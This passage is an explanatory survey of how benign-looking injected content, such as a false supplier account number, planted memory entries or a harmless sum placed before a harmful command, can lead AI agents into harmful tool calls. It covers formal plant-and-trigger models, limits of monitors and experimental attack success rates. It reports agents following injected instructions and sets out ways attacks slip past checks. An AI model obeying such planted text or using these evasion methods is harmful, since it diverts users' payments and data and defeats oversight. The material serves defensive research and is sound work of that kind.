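# How benign injected content can weaken an AI agent's safety response before a later action

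## How text from outside enters an agent's context and affects later actions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, and reading their results in a loop. Outsiders, such as website owners, email senders and writers of shared files, write much of what the agent reads, and any of them can influence what it does next. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for placing text in such material to change the agent's behaviour. The best-known form is a hidden command. A less conspicuous form is *benign injected content*, which is text that a reviewer who saw it alone would judge harmless, but that makes a harmful tool call or answer more likely several steps, or several days, later. In the meantime, it may weaken the agent's *safety response*, which is the refusal, warning, check or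 request for confirmation that a model produces when an action looks harmful.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's software agent, runs on. The program around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools to form a prompt. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds with a message instead of a tool call. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

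*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, gives notation for the loop. Hₜ is the context at the start of step t, which is all the text the model reads when choosing its next action. It contains the user's task and every action and result so far. Each action consists of optional text, such as reasoning, and a set of tool calls, Cₜ. If Cₜ is empty, the run ends and the agent waits for the user. Because the context accumulates, a web page that the agent opened at step 2 is still part of the input at step 40 and can affect an action that has no visible connection with browsing.

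The same holds from one request to the next, because Codex resends the earlier messages and tool calls with each new message. Within a run, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before. The only limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. As a conversation approaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. Bolin writes that in an early version, the model produced a summary, which became the new input. Such a summary can keep a fact but omit its source. Many agents also have *persistent state*, which is everything they keep between user requests: conversation history, memory entries, instruction files and reusable skills. A sentence from a web page can therefore stay in an agent's history or memory long after the agent visited the page.

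### One sequence of tokens

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence. OpenAI (2025) documents the format for its gpt-oss models, in which every message has a header giving its role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. In the guide's weather example, one string contains the developer's instruction to use a friendly tone, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its call to a weather function and the returned data, in that order, with special marker tokens between them. When messages conflict, system messages rank highest and tool output ranks lowest, so a web page is supposed to have less authority than anything else in the context.

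Training teaches the model this ranking, and nothing in the sequence enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, where text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting the input as an instruction. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also traces many weaknesses of these systems to data and instructions sharing a channel.

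*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a text's style affected how models represented its role more than its label did. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of several models, using identical web text wrapped in different role markers so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. The classifiers identified text in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the share of successful attacks rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

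That is good evidence for why an agent can mistake a command in a web page for one from the user. It covers only part of the present subject, because a false bank account number doesn't imitate anyone. An agent can correctly classify the number as data from a website and still send money to the account.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types in the manipulative text. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the system will read, and NIST notes that the user is often the one harmed. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter may never find out. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists several kinds of vulnerable systems,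 including browsers that navigate pages by themselves, chatbots with web search, and small custom agents that extract product data or monitor a page for changes.

*AgentSys* (2026) gives three reasons why injection attacks are more dangerous against agents. An innocent user can trigger the attack by asking the agent to fetch material that contains the injected text. The agent's tools can do more damage than a bad answer can. An attacker can also plant text in many pages at once without contacting the agents that will read them. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent attacked this way to a *confused deputy*, the security term for a privileged program that an unprivileged party tricks into misusing its authority.

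Many definitions of indirect injection, including the one in that paper, require the outside text to contain instructions that the model then follows. Here the term covers any text that a third party places in material the agent reads, in order to change what the agent does. This includes a false account number, which contains no instructions but causes the victim the same loss.

### Safety training and guard models

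After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers give it safety training, which uses example answers and human ratings to make harmful outputs less likely. Safety training also covers how the model treats outside text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says the model should treat instructions inside tool results and documents as information, not as commands.

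A guard model is a separate classifier that labels inputs, outputs or tool calls as safe or unsafe, so the surrounding program can block the unsafe ones. NIST warns that attackers can fool these detectors too, and that a detector may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors.

Both work best against text that is recognisable as an attack. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that resists an injected command because it recognises the text as tool output from one that resists because the command resembles attacks in its training data. A plain statement of fact does not resemble those attacks, so the second kind of resistance does not help against it. A rule against obeying commands also does not determine whether the model should believe a supplier's web page. Anthropic leaves that to the model's judgement, saying that it may reasonably trust an established programming tool and should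 be sceptical of unreliable websites. A guard model is further limited if it performs an *item-by-item check*, which judges one message, document or action without the history around it. A *trajectory check* judges a whole sequence of messages and actions, so it could in principle connect a payment with the page that supplied the account number.

### Three meanings of "benign"

Research on harmless-looking content covers three situations that have little in common beyond the innocent first impression.

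In one pattern, a harmful request follows a harmless one. NIST cites Crescendo, an attack in which someone converses with a model over several turns, starting with seemingly benign prompts, until it produces something its safety training should have prevented. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for testing agents, includes a version in which the harmful step comes late in a legitimate workflow and looks like a continuation of it. The final request is still visibly harmful, but the earlier turns may change how the model responds to it.

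Text entering the context can also be a genuine document that contains no commands or lies, such as an encyclopedia article or a long but ordinary report. In *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) describe two ways injection can happen without an attacker. A badly worded question can accidentally override the system's instructions, and drift over a long chat can change an agent's behaviour without any overriding command. If genuine documents do weaken the safety response, a filter for malicious text would not catch them.

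Injected text can also state a false fact or policy, such as a deadline, an approval rule or a new address, that reads as ordinary data. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) describes claims of this sort attached to an action that the agent is normally able to perform. The agent cannot check such a claim locally, so it can only believe or refuse it. The wording does not reveal the harm. Detecting it requires knowing that the claim is false, and that knowledge usually lies outside the context.

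Studies also differ in who wants the harm, and this changes what a good safety response is. In a Crescendo-style conversation, the user wants it and writes every turn. In indirect injection, a third party wants it, and the user would object if they knew. In cases of drift, nobody wants it. Asking for confirmation protects a user against a third party, but an ill-intentioned user will confirm. Refusing outright stops an ill-intentioned user, but a third party's victim usually has a legitimate task and needs the agent to finish it with the right data. Evidence that a model resists manipulative users therefore doesn't show that it will resist manipulation through a web page.

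### A payment to the wrong account

In a hypothetical case, an employee at a small firm asks an AI agent to look up delivery times on a supplier's website. An attacker has broken into the site and changed only the supplier's bank account number. The agent reports the delivery times and also saves the new number to its memory, because it keeps the supplier records current. A week later, the employee asks it to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent retrieves the saved number and sends the payment to the attacker.

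This chain contains no command, and the employee did ask for the payment. A safety response could have come at four points.

| Moment | What a check could see | Possible safety response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the page | An account number on a known supplier's site | Treat payment details from a web page as unconfirmed |
| The agent saves the number | A new number replacing an old one, during a task about delivery times | Ask the employee before overwriting, and record the source |
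| The agent retrieves the record | A stored number, perhaps without its source | Compare it with the invoice and earlier payments |
| The agent prepares the payment | A familiar supplier, a plausible amount, an account never used before | Hold the payment and point out the change |

An item-by-item check could easily pass all four items, because suppliers do change banks. The agent has the most evidence at the moment of saving, when the page, the old number and the unrelated task are all in its context. Less of that evidence is available later. Even an agent that noticed something odd may lose track of it, because OpenAI tells developers using its format to drop the model's earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer. A doubt that appeared only in the reasoning would be gone by the next request.

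The last chance to catch the problem is at the payment itself. In joint guidance from May 2026, ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and five partner agencies advise that a human should approve high-impact actions, and that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions those are. They describe a similar scenario in which an attacker compromises a minor tool, inherits a procurement agent's broad privileges and approves payments without raising an alert. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out the actions. In the invented case, human approval would help the firm only if the screen showed that the account had changed, because an employee who saw just the supplier's name and the amount would approve the payment.

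*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests something similar across four separate sessions, with the original conversation gone by the last. In session one, the agent is asked to find compliance rules in a document store and save them to memory, and one of the documents contains the attacker's instruction. Two ordinary sessions follow. In session four, the attacker wants the agent to email a document to an outside address. As in the supplier case, the text is planted in one session and triggered in a later one. But storage is easier here than in the supplier case, because the request tells the agent to save what it finds, and a filter has more to detect, because the planted text is an instruction.

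### Attack success rate

The usual measure in such experiments is the *attack success rate*, the share of test runs in which the attacker achieves their aim. The rate depends on what counts as success. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) counted a run as a success only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a tool call, so mentioning it in a reply was not enough. The study used 20 scenarios, and the rate was 0% in runs with no injection.

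Rashidi also separated the failed attacks into runs in which the agent read the injected text without acting on it and runs in which it never reached the text. With the text in the first tool result, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, carried out the attack in 12 of 20 runs, resisted it in six and never reached it in two. With the text in the second tool result, it carried out the attack in four runs, resisted it in three and never reached it in 13. The attack's success rate fell from 60% to 20%, mostly because the agent reached the text less often. Among runs in which the agent read the text, the rate fell from 67% (12 of 18) to 57% (four of seven), which may not be a real difference given such small numbers.

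These were overt commands aimed at a weak model, so the percentages provide little evidence about benign content or current agents, but the method still applies. In the supplier case, a low success rate could mean that the agent questioned the new number, never saved it, or looked up the account somewhere else. A high rate also needs a comparison, since an agent may sometimes take a harmful action with no injected content in its context. The effect of the content is the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between runs with it and otherwise identical runs without it.

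## Formal models of an early input that causes a later action

In the supplier case, text from a web page changes what the agent stores, and a week later the stored text changes a payment. Researchers have described this structure formally, which helps show what information is available to a check at each point. In some cases, the formal description also reveals a limit that no improvement to the check can overcome.

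### Planting and triggering

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into numbered interactions. An interaction is everything the agent does in response to one user request, so the index t counts requests, not tool calls.

| Symbol | Meaning | Supplier case, first request | Supplier case, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(t) | The user's request | Look up delivery times | Pay the latest invoice |
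| s(t) | Persistent state at the start | The correct account number | The attacker's account number |
| g(t) | The agent's actions and their results | Opens the page, saves the new number | Retrieves the number, sends the payment |
| U(h(t)) | 1 if the attacker achieves the aim in this interaction, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

The full record of an interaction is h(t) = (x(t), s(t), g(t)). After each interaction, the persistent state changes:

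s(t+1) = f(s(t), h(t))

The function f updates the state, which may happen through a deliberate save, an automatic summary or the addition of the latest messages to the conversation history. In the *planting* stage, an attacker's text appears among the tool results in g(t), and f carries it into s(t+1). No harm occurs yet, so U = 0. In the *trigger* stage, k requests later, the agent's action depends on s(t+k) and causes harm, so U = 1. Li and colleagues call this a sleeper attack. The request that triggers it can be harmless and unrelated to the first one.

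During the payment, g(t+k) contains no new text from the attacker, because the false number comes from the agent's own memory. Li and colleagues point out that a defence may therefore miss the attack if it inspects only what arrives during each request. The value of U depends on what counts as harm. If only theft counts, no harm has occurred on the first day. If the firm treats any unconfirmed change to a bank record as a violation, U is already 1 at planting, and the violation can be detected a week before the payment.

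*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) separates writing to memory from reading it. In Li and colleagues' notation, the agent starts an interaction with c(t) = ρ(s(t), x(t)), where ρ is the retrieval process and c(t) is the part of memory it selects for the current request. The false number has to survive the write, and retrieval then has to select it. Suppose it survives in 70% of cases, retrieval selects it in half of those, and the agent acts on it in 60% of the cases where it is retrieved. The attack then succeeds in 21% of all cases, even though the agent usually acts on the false number when it reads it.

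A value of U(h(t+k)) = 1 does not by itself show that the planted text caused the harm. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) measure a memory record's influence by removing it and running the request again. The influence of record i is Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ), where r is the response with all the retrieved records, r₋ᵢ is the response without record i, and d measures the difference between them. They then subtract the record's influence on an ordinary request from its influence on the trigger request. The stored account number would have almost no influence on a question about delivery times but a large influence on a payment.

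### From history to action

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, concentrates on the step just before the action:

a = M(E(H))

H is the raw history, E is the software that assembles a context from it, M is the model and a is the resulting action. E selects, shortens, summarises and reorders parts of the history. M receives only the resulting context, E(H), so a rule that is in H but missing from E(H) cannot affect what the agent does.

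Harmless text can therefore also weaken a safety response by taking up space. Suppose the employee begins a long session by telling the agent never to pay a changed account without a phone call, and several long product catalogues follow. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three ways the rule could fail. E may drop it (eviction), a summary may turn it into "check payment details where appropriate" (semantic weakening), or the rule may survive but become attached to a different supplier (misbinding). An attacker who controls only the length and timing of ordinary documents could contribute to any of these failures, as could a heavy workload with no attacker involved.

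The evidence that this leads to harm is weak so far. Santos-Grueiro replayed real histories from two agent frameworks while artificially increasing the pressure on space. Several context managers dropped or weakened rules placed in an early ordinary message, while the same rules always survived in protected system state. But in the original histories, the competing material never exceeded about 11% of the space available for it. In a separate test of 90 runs, the models proposed no unsafe actions even where a rule was missing or damaged. A model may behave safely without the rule because of its training or because the task gives it no reason to act unsafely.

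The formula is more useful for showing where a developer can intervene. A developer can control what enters H, for instance by recording the source of each memory entry. At E, Santos-Grueiro recommends reserving space for rules, checking before each model call that every applicable rule fits, and stopping if one does not. In a test with too many rules for the available space, software that re-inserted the active rules continued with an incomplete set in 25 of 48 cases and gave no warning. With the extra check, it stopped in all 25. Safety training acts on M. Ordinary code can compare the proposed action a with a fixed rule, such as a list of approved accounts. This comparison works even if E has lost the rule and M's output is based on the false number, provided that the agent cannot edit the list.

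### The limit of an item-by-item check

Suppose the same message m, giving a supplier's new account number, is genuine in one history and fraudulent in another. A check whose only input is m must block it with the same probability p in both histories, where p is 0 or 1 if the check is deterministic. It blocks the genuine message with probability p and misses the fraud with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

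Take 100 identical-looking notes, of which one is malicious:

| Policy | Malicious notes missed | Genuine notes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every note | 1 | 0 |
| Block each note with probability 50% | 0.5 on average | 49.5 on average |
| Block every note | 0 | 99 |

Passing everything is 99% accurate and catches nothing. Blocking more notes catches more fraud only in proportion to the genuine notes it blocks.

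The right policy then depends on the cost of unnecessary calls and the loss a malicious note would cause. If blocking a note means that someone phones the supplier, at €20 a call, the 99 unnecessary calls cost €1,980. That is worth paying if the malicious note would divert a €10,000 invoice, but not if it would only misstate a delivery date. More information could reduce the cost. If the check also used the user's task as input, and the malicious note and nine genuine ones arrived during tasks unrelated to payment, holding those ten notes would catch the fraud with nine unnecessary calls. An attacker who knew this could avoid the check by waiting for a task that concerns payment.

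The argument applies however capable the check is, so a better model doesn't help. But it requires that the malicious and genuine texts be indistinguishable and that the check have no other information to use. The trade-off also matters only if genuine versions occur and blocking them does harm. A firm whose suppliers never announce bank changes on their websites could block every such note without blocking a genuine one.

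If the two kinds of text are similar but not identical, the limit is less strict. The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the *total variation distance* between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that their two distributions assign to the same set of texts. With a distance of 0.3, a check that blocks 5% of genuine notes can catch at most 35% of malicious ones. The distance between overt commands and ordinary text is usually large. Account numbers are close to the worst case for detection, since it is hard to tell from the digits who owns the account.

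Gao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to filters that inspect memory entries before the agent saves them. In one of their examples, an attacker says in separate conversations that a company has two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and that it has a particular address. The danger arises when the agent retrieves these statements together. To detect such cases, the researchers compute Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ), where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the effects of removing each record separately and d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ) is the effect of removing both. If the attack needs both records, removing either or both changes the response completely, so all three effects are 1 and Ω = 1.

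They conclude that a filter that checks records as they are written must either admit such records or block useful ones. This holds only if the records look ordinary. Another of their examples is an instruction to send blind copies of a financial report to an outside address, and a reasonable filter could flag that instruction when it arrives.

### What more history can add

The limit can still apply when a monitor remembers earlier steps. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a version of it for agents that run through many iterations without supervision. Their monitor receives each iteration's goal, tool results, actions and recalled memory. If the full sequence of this data has the same probability distribution in attacked and benign runs, the monitor raises an alarm equally often in both. To detect at least 95% of attacks, it would have to raise false alarms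 in at least 95% of benign runs. Storing the same data for longer does not help, but outside evidence that differs between attacked and benign runs can permit perfect detection.

The condition is hard to meet because it covers the entire run, including the moment of harm. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their example of an attack assembled from fragments meets it, since the recalled fragments may be visible together at the end. In the supplier case, a monitor that kept the page, the old number and the original task could probably distinguish the change from most genuine bank changes.

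Some violations cannot be detected even from a complete record of one run. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. The user has the same free slots in two runs, but in one run a busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers different times because of it. Each offer is acceptable by itself, and only comparing the runs shows that the secret influenced the assistant. The rule constrains pairs of runs, so any single run satisfies it. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore detects none of these violations.

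That result does not extend to every rule about history. Pandey and colleagues also consider rules about the user's intent, consent, delegated authority and how data reached an output. A monitor with the right records can enforce all of these within one run. One such rule is "Never pay an account whose only source is a web page." Enforcing it in the supplier case requires a record of the account's source that lasts through the week between the two requests.

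### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the argument to everything an agent can observe. It starts from *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. The relevant facts include the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared.

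The paper's main text, first published in May 2026, argues informally that an attacker can mislead an agent in two ways. The attacker can supply a false fact that would make an action appropriate if it were true, such as a policy that allows the assistant to reply automatically. The attacker can also state the facts of the request correctly but manipulate the agent's judgement about what the user would want, for example by inventing an important client who may leave if the meeting is not confirmed. An agent that rejects all such claims will reject some true ones.

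The November 2026 version adds a short formal proof. It considers two states of the world, w⁺, in which an action is appropriate, and w⁻, in which an attacker has made it look appropriate. The agent observes the same conversation history, memory, tool results and outcome of any verification in both states, so it must act with the same probability p in both. Its chance of carrying out the attack in w⁻ is therefore p, and its chance of blocking the appropriate action in w⁺ is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

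The theorem holds only if such a pair exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not proved that one exists in every deployment. A corollary says that the trade-off persists under every available method of verification, but it assumes that each method leaves at least one such pair. They expect this because attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each method checks only some claims. This argument is plausible for an assistant with broad access to email, but it is informal, and the "always" in the paper's title depends on it.

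Adding provenance or history to the check is therefore a good reply to the theorem, as long as the added information differs between the two states. Calling the supplier on a previously known phone number should produce a different answer when the account change is fraudulent. The theorem then no longer applies to that pair, and the attacker has to find another pair, perhaps by also compromising the phone line. A label recording only that the number came from the supplier's website would be the same in both states and would not help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest verifying senders cryptographically, consulting outside records and asking the user. Asking the user makes the agent less autonomous, however, and their conclusion concerns a fully autonomous agent.

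History can also help in practice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents whose users had delegated a limited set of tasks in general terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests outside that set when it had no history, and 7.0% after it had seen some legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. But an attacker who can shape the early history may also shape what later looks normal. For example, if a false account number stays in memory for a year, the genuine one will look like a suspicious change.

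*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) uses a different argument to reach an impossibility result about wrappers that rewrite prompts before they reach a model. If a wrapper always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave some prompt on the boundary of the safe region unchanged, so it cannot make every output safe. The result does not cover a filter that simply blocks some prompts, because such a filter can block one prompt and allow a nearly identical one.

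Another approach is to restrict what the agent can do after reading untrusted text, instead of judging the text. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) analyses agents that fix a plan of tool calls before reading anything untrusted. By the time the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call. A computer-checked proof shows that this agent leaks no more of the user's data than one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single tool call and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.

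This is compatible with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem because the monitor treats genuine and malicious text alike, so an agent that must reply to an email after reading it can no longer do so. The proof also covers only leaks, not diverted payments. Dongol notes that withdrawing tools does not stop an injection that permanently overwrites a value the plan will later use. The false account number works in much the same way, since the employee requested the payment and only the destination is wrong.

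## Experiments that put a harmless step before a harmful one

*Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether a harmless step makes a later harmful one more likely. The idea comes from the *foot-in-the-door* effect in social psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. In the agent version, the attacker's text contains a trivial request, such as a sum, and a harmful instruction. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) uses the same name for a different attack, in which a user gradually moves from slightly harmful requests to seriously harmful ones.

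### A sum before a harmful instruction

The agents in the test follow the ReAct format, in which the model writes out a thought before each tool call. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to fix a bug on a WordPress website, and the agent opens a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker has added two requests to the report, one to calculate 2 + 4 and one to send the attacker the website's administrator credentials. The agent includes both requests in its next thought and carries them out.

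Nakash and colleagues focused on 510 direct-harm cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that Zhan and colleagues published in 2024. In these cases, the attacker wants a single harmful action, such as a money transfer. They ran four models, first with the harmful instruction alone and then with a harmless request added. Each of the eight harmless requests needed a different tool: a calculator, a currency converter, a timer, a clock, a time-difference tool, a character counter, a current-weather report and a forecast. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the targeted tool with the attacker's parameters.

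| Model | Harmful instruction alone | Harmless request added, tool available | Harmless request added, tool unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30.3% | 66.2% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 91.6% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 57.5% | 93.8% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 54.1% | 29.0% |
| Mean | 41.9% | 76.4% | 47.0% |

The last two columns are averages over the eight requests. When the tool was available, the harmless request raised the mean success rate by 34.5 percentage points, with increases for every model and every tool. On GPT-4o-mini, even the least effective request, a currency conversion, raised the rate to 49.7%. The effect was similar in a second set of 544 cases, in which the attacker wanted to steal data. There, a request to calculate a sum raised the mean from 54.9% to 80.2%, although Mixtral's rate rose by only 5.8 points.

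The evidence is weaker for harmless requests that need a tool the agent lacks. The paper reports a 15-point increase in how often agents followed the harmful instruction, but that figure is for the calculator, which had a larger effect than the other seven tools on three of the four models. The average increase across all eight tools was about five points. This increase came from GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral, while both Llama models followed the harmful instruction slightly less often than they did without the harmless request.

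### Position and timing

Nakash and colleagues also varied where the harmless request appeared in the text and when the agent was told to carry it out. Putting the request before the harmful instruction raised the attack's success rate by 13.1 percentage points on average. Telling the agent to do the harmless task first raised it by only 4.6 points. Llama-3 didn't follow the second pattern. Attacks on it succeeded most often when the harmless request came first in the text but was to be carried out last.

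All four arrangements succeeded more often than the harmful instruction alone, including the one in which the harmless request came second in both respects. That result does not fit the foot-in-the-door analogy well, because an agent that has not yet carried out the harmless request has not complied with anything it could try to stay consistent with. Asking for the sum may instead make the injected text look like an ordinary list of chores, or draw the agent's attention away from the harmful instruction. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because no condition replaced the harmless request with an equally long statement that asked for nothing.

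### Inserting thoughts

As an explanation, Nakash and colleagues propose that a ReAct agent judges whether a request is safe while it is forming its thought. Once the thought includes an action, the agent usually carries it out and seldom re-examines it. They suspect that training contributes to this, since developers often train such agents on examples in which an action always follows a thought. A harmless request would then help the attacker by bringing the harmful request into the thought with it. In some successful attacks, the agent expressed doubt about the harmful instruction in its thought but followed it anyway.

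To test this, the researchers wrote the agent's first thought after the injection themselves. When the thought included the harmful action, mean success rose from 41.9% to 87.8% without any harmless request, and on GPT-4o-mini it rose from 9.3% to 95.4%. When the injected text also contained a sum and the thought included both actions, the mean was 97.1%. If the thought mentioned only the sum, the mean was 93.0%, compared with 81.8% when the agent wrote its own thought after the same injected text. Starting on the harmless task therefore seems to make the harmful one more likely, even before the agent has written any plan for it.

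These results support the explanation well for GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral, but less well for the Llama models. With the harmful action already in the thought and no sum, Llama-3.1 carried out the action in 77.6% of cases and Llama-3 in 79.7%. Adding a sum instead, without changing the thought, gave higher rates of 96.0% and 93.9%. If the thought alone determined whether the models acted, putting the harmful action in it should have raised the rates at least as much as adding a sum did. The data-stealing cases also fit the explanation poorly, since inserting the harmless thought lowered Llama-3.1's rate from 91.5% to 65.0%. The harmless request probably also affects what the Llama models do after the thought.

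Researchers insert thoughts into an agent's reasoning to study it, but someone who controls only a web page normally cannot do this. Ye and colleagues found that models treat text written in the style of their own reasoning as reasoning, which suggests that an attacker might achieve some of the same effect by imitating that style.

### Checking the thought before the action

If agents rarely reconsider a planned action, a check between the thought and the action should help. Nakash and colleagues tested three such checks on the plain attack and on the version with a sum. The success rates below are averages over the four models.

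| Defence | What it does | Harmful instruction alone | With a sum | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42% | 82% | |
| Self-reflection | The prompt tells the agent to assess the safety of each thought | 38% | 80% | 0% |
| Hesitation check | A second model looks for doubt or reluctance in the thought | 34% | 70% | 0% |
| Safety check | A reviewing model decides whether proceeding is safe and appropriate | 4% | 7% | 16% |

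Asking the agent to reflect did almost nothing. The hesitation check helped most on Llama-3, where it reduced the success rate from 93.9% to 64.3%. On GPT-4o-mini it reduced the rate by only 3.5 points, which suggests that the model's output usually contained no sign of doubt before it obeyed.

The general safety check stopped most attacks, but it also flagged 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts generated by GPT-4o. If a legitimate task involves five such checks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. Nakash and colleagues warn that people who receive too many alerts stop reading them carefully. The check may also do worse on unfamiliar attacks, because its prompt contains worked examples of out-of-place requests that closely resemble the benchmark's cases. One example is an instruction in a code repository to change a traffic light.

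All three defences depend on the agent's thought looking odd. In the supplier case, the agent's thought before the payment would be that the user wants to pay an invoice and that the account number is on file. A reviewer that saw only this thought would have no reason to stop the payment.

### How much the 2024 result shows

The four models are old, and GPT-4o-mini simulated the results of the agents' tool calls, so the experiment involved no real accounts or websites. The success rates also leave out invalid outputs, such as calls to tools that don't exist. In the paper's appendix, the mean share of valid outputs is 71.8% for the harmful instruction alone and 90.1% with a harmless request added, although the paper describes this share as stable. For Llama-3.1, it rose from 51.2% to 88.8%.

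The effect remains under any way of counting the excluded runs. If every invalid output counts as a failed attack, the harmless request raises mean success from about 27% to about 69%, a larger gain than the published one. Under the least favourable assumption, that every excluded run would have succeeded without the harmless request and failed with it, mean success still rises from about 55% to about 69%.

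The larger limitation is that the harmful instruction was in the same text as the harmless request. A reviewer who read the whole bug report would find an instruction to send credentials to a stranger, and a filter for malicious text could find it too. Only the sum was benign in the injected text. The experiment therefore shows that harmless text can strengthen an overt command next to it, but not that it can weaken a safety response to a command that arrives separately. When experimenters separate fetching a document from the harmful request, the result can be the opposite, as the next section describes.

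### Gradual and one-shot attacks

In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread an attack over several tool results. Their *task injection* splits a harmful task into steps and connects them to the user's task through intermediate actions that look reasonable. For instance, an agent adding a calendar event first gets a reason to search the user's email, and the search then provides a reason to send an email. They compared this with a one-shot attack, a single message telling the agent to put the harmful task first.

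| Model | One-shot attack | Gradual attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 11.2 |
| Llama-3 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The rise from 62.5% to 79.9% highlighted in the paper's text is for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Of the three newest models, only GPT-5.1 shows a clear increase.

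The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of going gradually. The one-shot attack was a fixed template that researchers had already used widely, while GPT-5.1 wrote the gradual attack for each case and could revise it over five rounds, with access to the target agent's tool calls and reasoning. Tailoring alone can make a large difference. In a small test on web agents, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) adapted two injections to their targets by changing at most 20% of the text, and their success rates rose by factors of 5.6 and 2.5.

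Jiang and colleagues argue that an attack's length matters more than revision, because success grew faster with the number of permitted attack turns than with the number of revisions. But some of that growth follows from the set-up, since an attack with zero turns must fail and one that needs three turns cannot finish in two. A fairer comparison would give a one-shot attack the same number of revisions as a multi-turn attack.

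The gradual attack also used text that was not benign, including forged role markers, invented policies and a fake system error in the published example. A small classifier trained to find malicious instructions in tool results reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%.

Another attack in the benchmark, *objective drifting*, uses text that is closer to benign. The user tells a shopping agent to minimise cost, and the attacker adds text about quality and durability to search results and product pages. In one example, the agent bought a T-shirt for $49.99 although it had seen a suitable one for $13.71. The attack succeeded in 73.7% of cases on GPT-5.1 and 5.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the added text included sales talk, false claims about the user's preferences, and orders to ignore the budget, and the published rates combine them.

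Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection, but attacks whose early step went through memory succeeded in 38.8% of cases. The attacker hid short statements of supposed user preferences in emails, code comments and product descriptions, and the agent's memory system saved them. When the user later made a risky request, the saved preferences made it look normal. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often Claude carried out the same requests without the planted memories, so it is unknown how much the memories contributed.

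### Injection depth and the 67% figure

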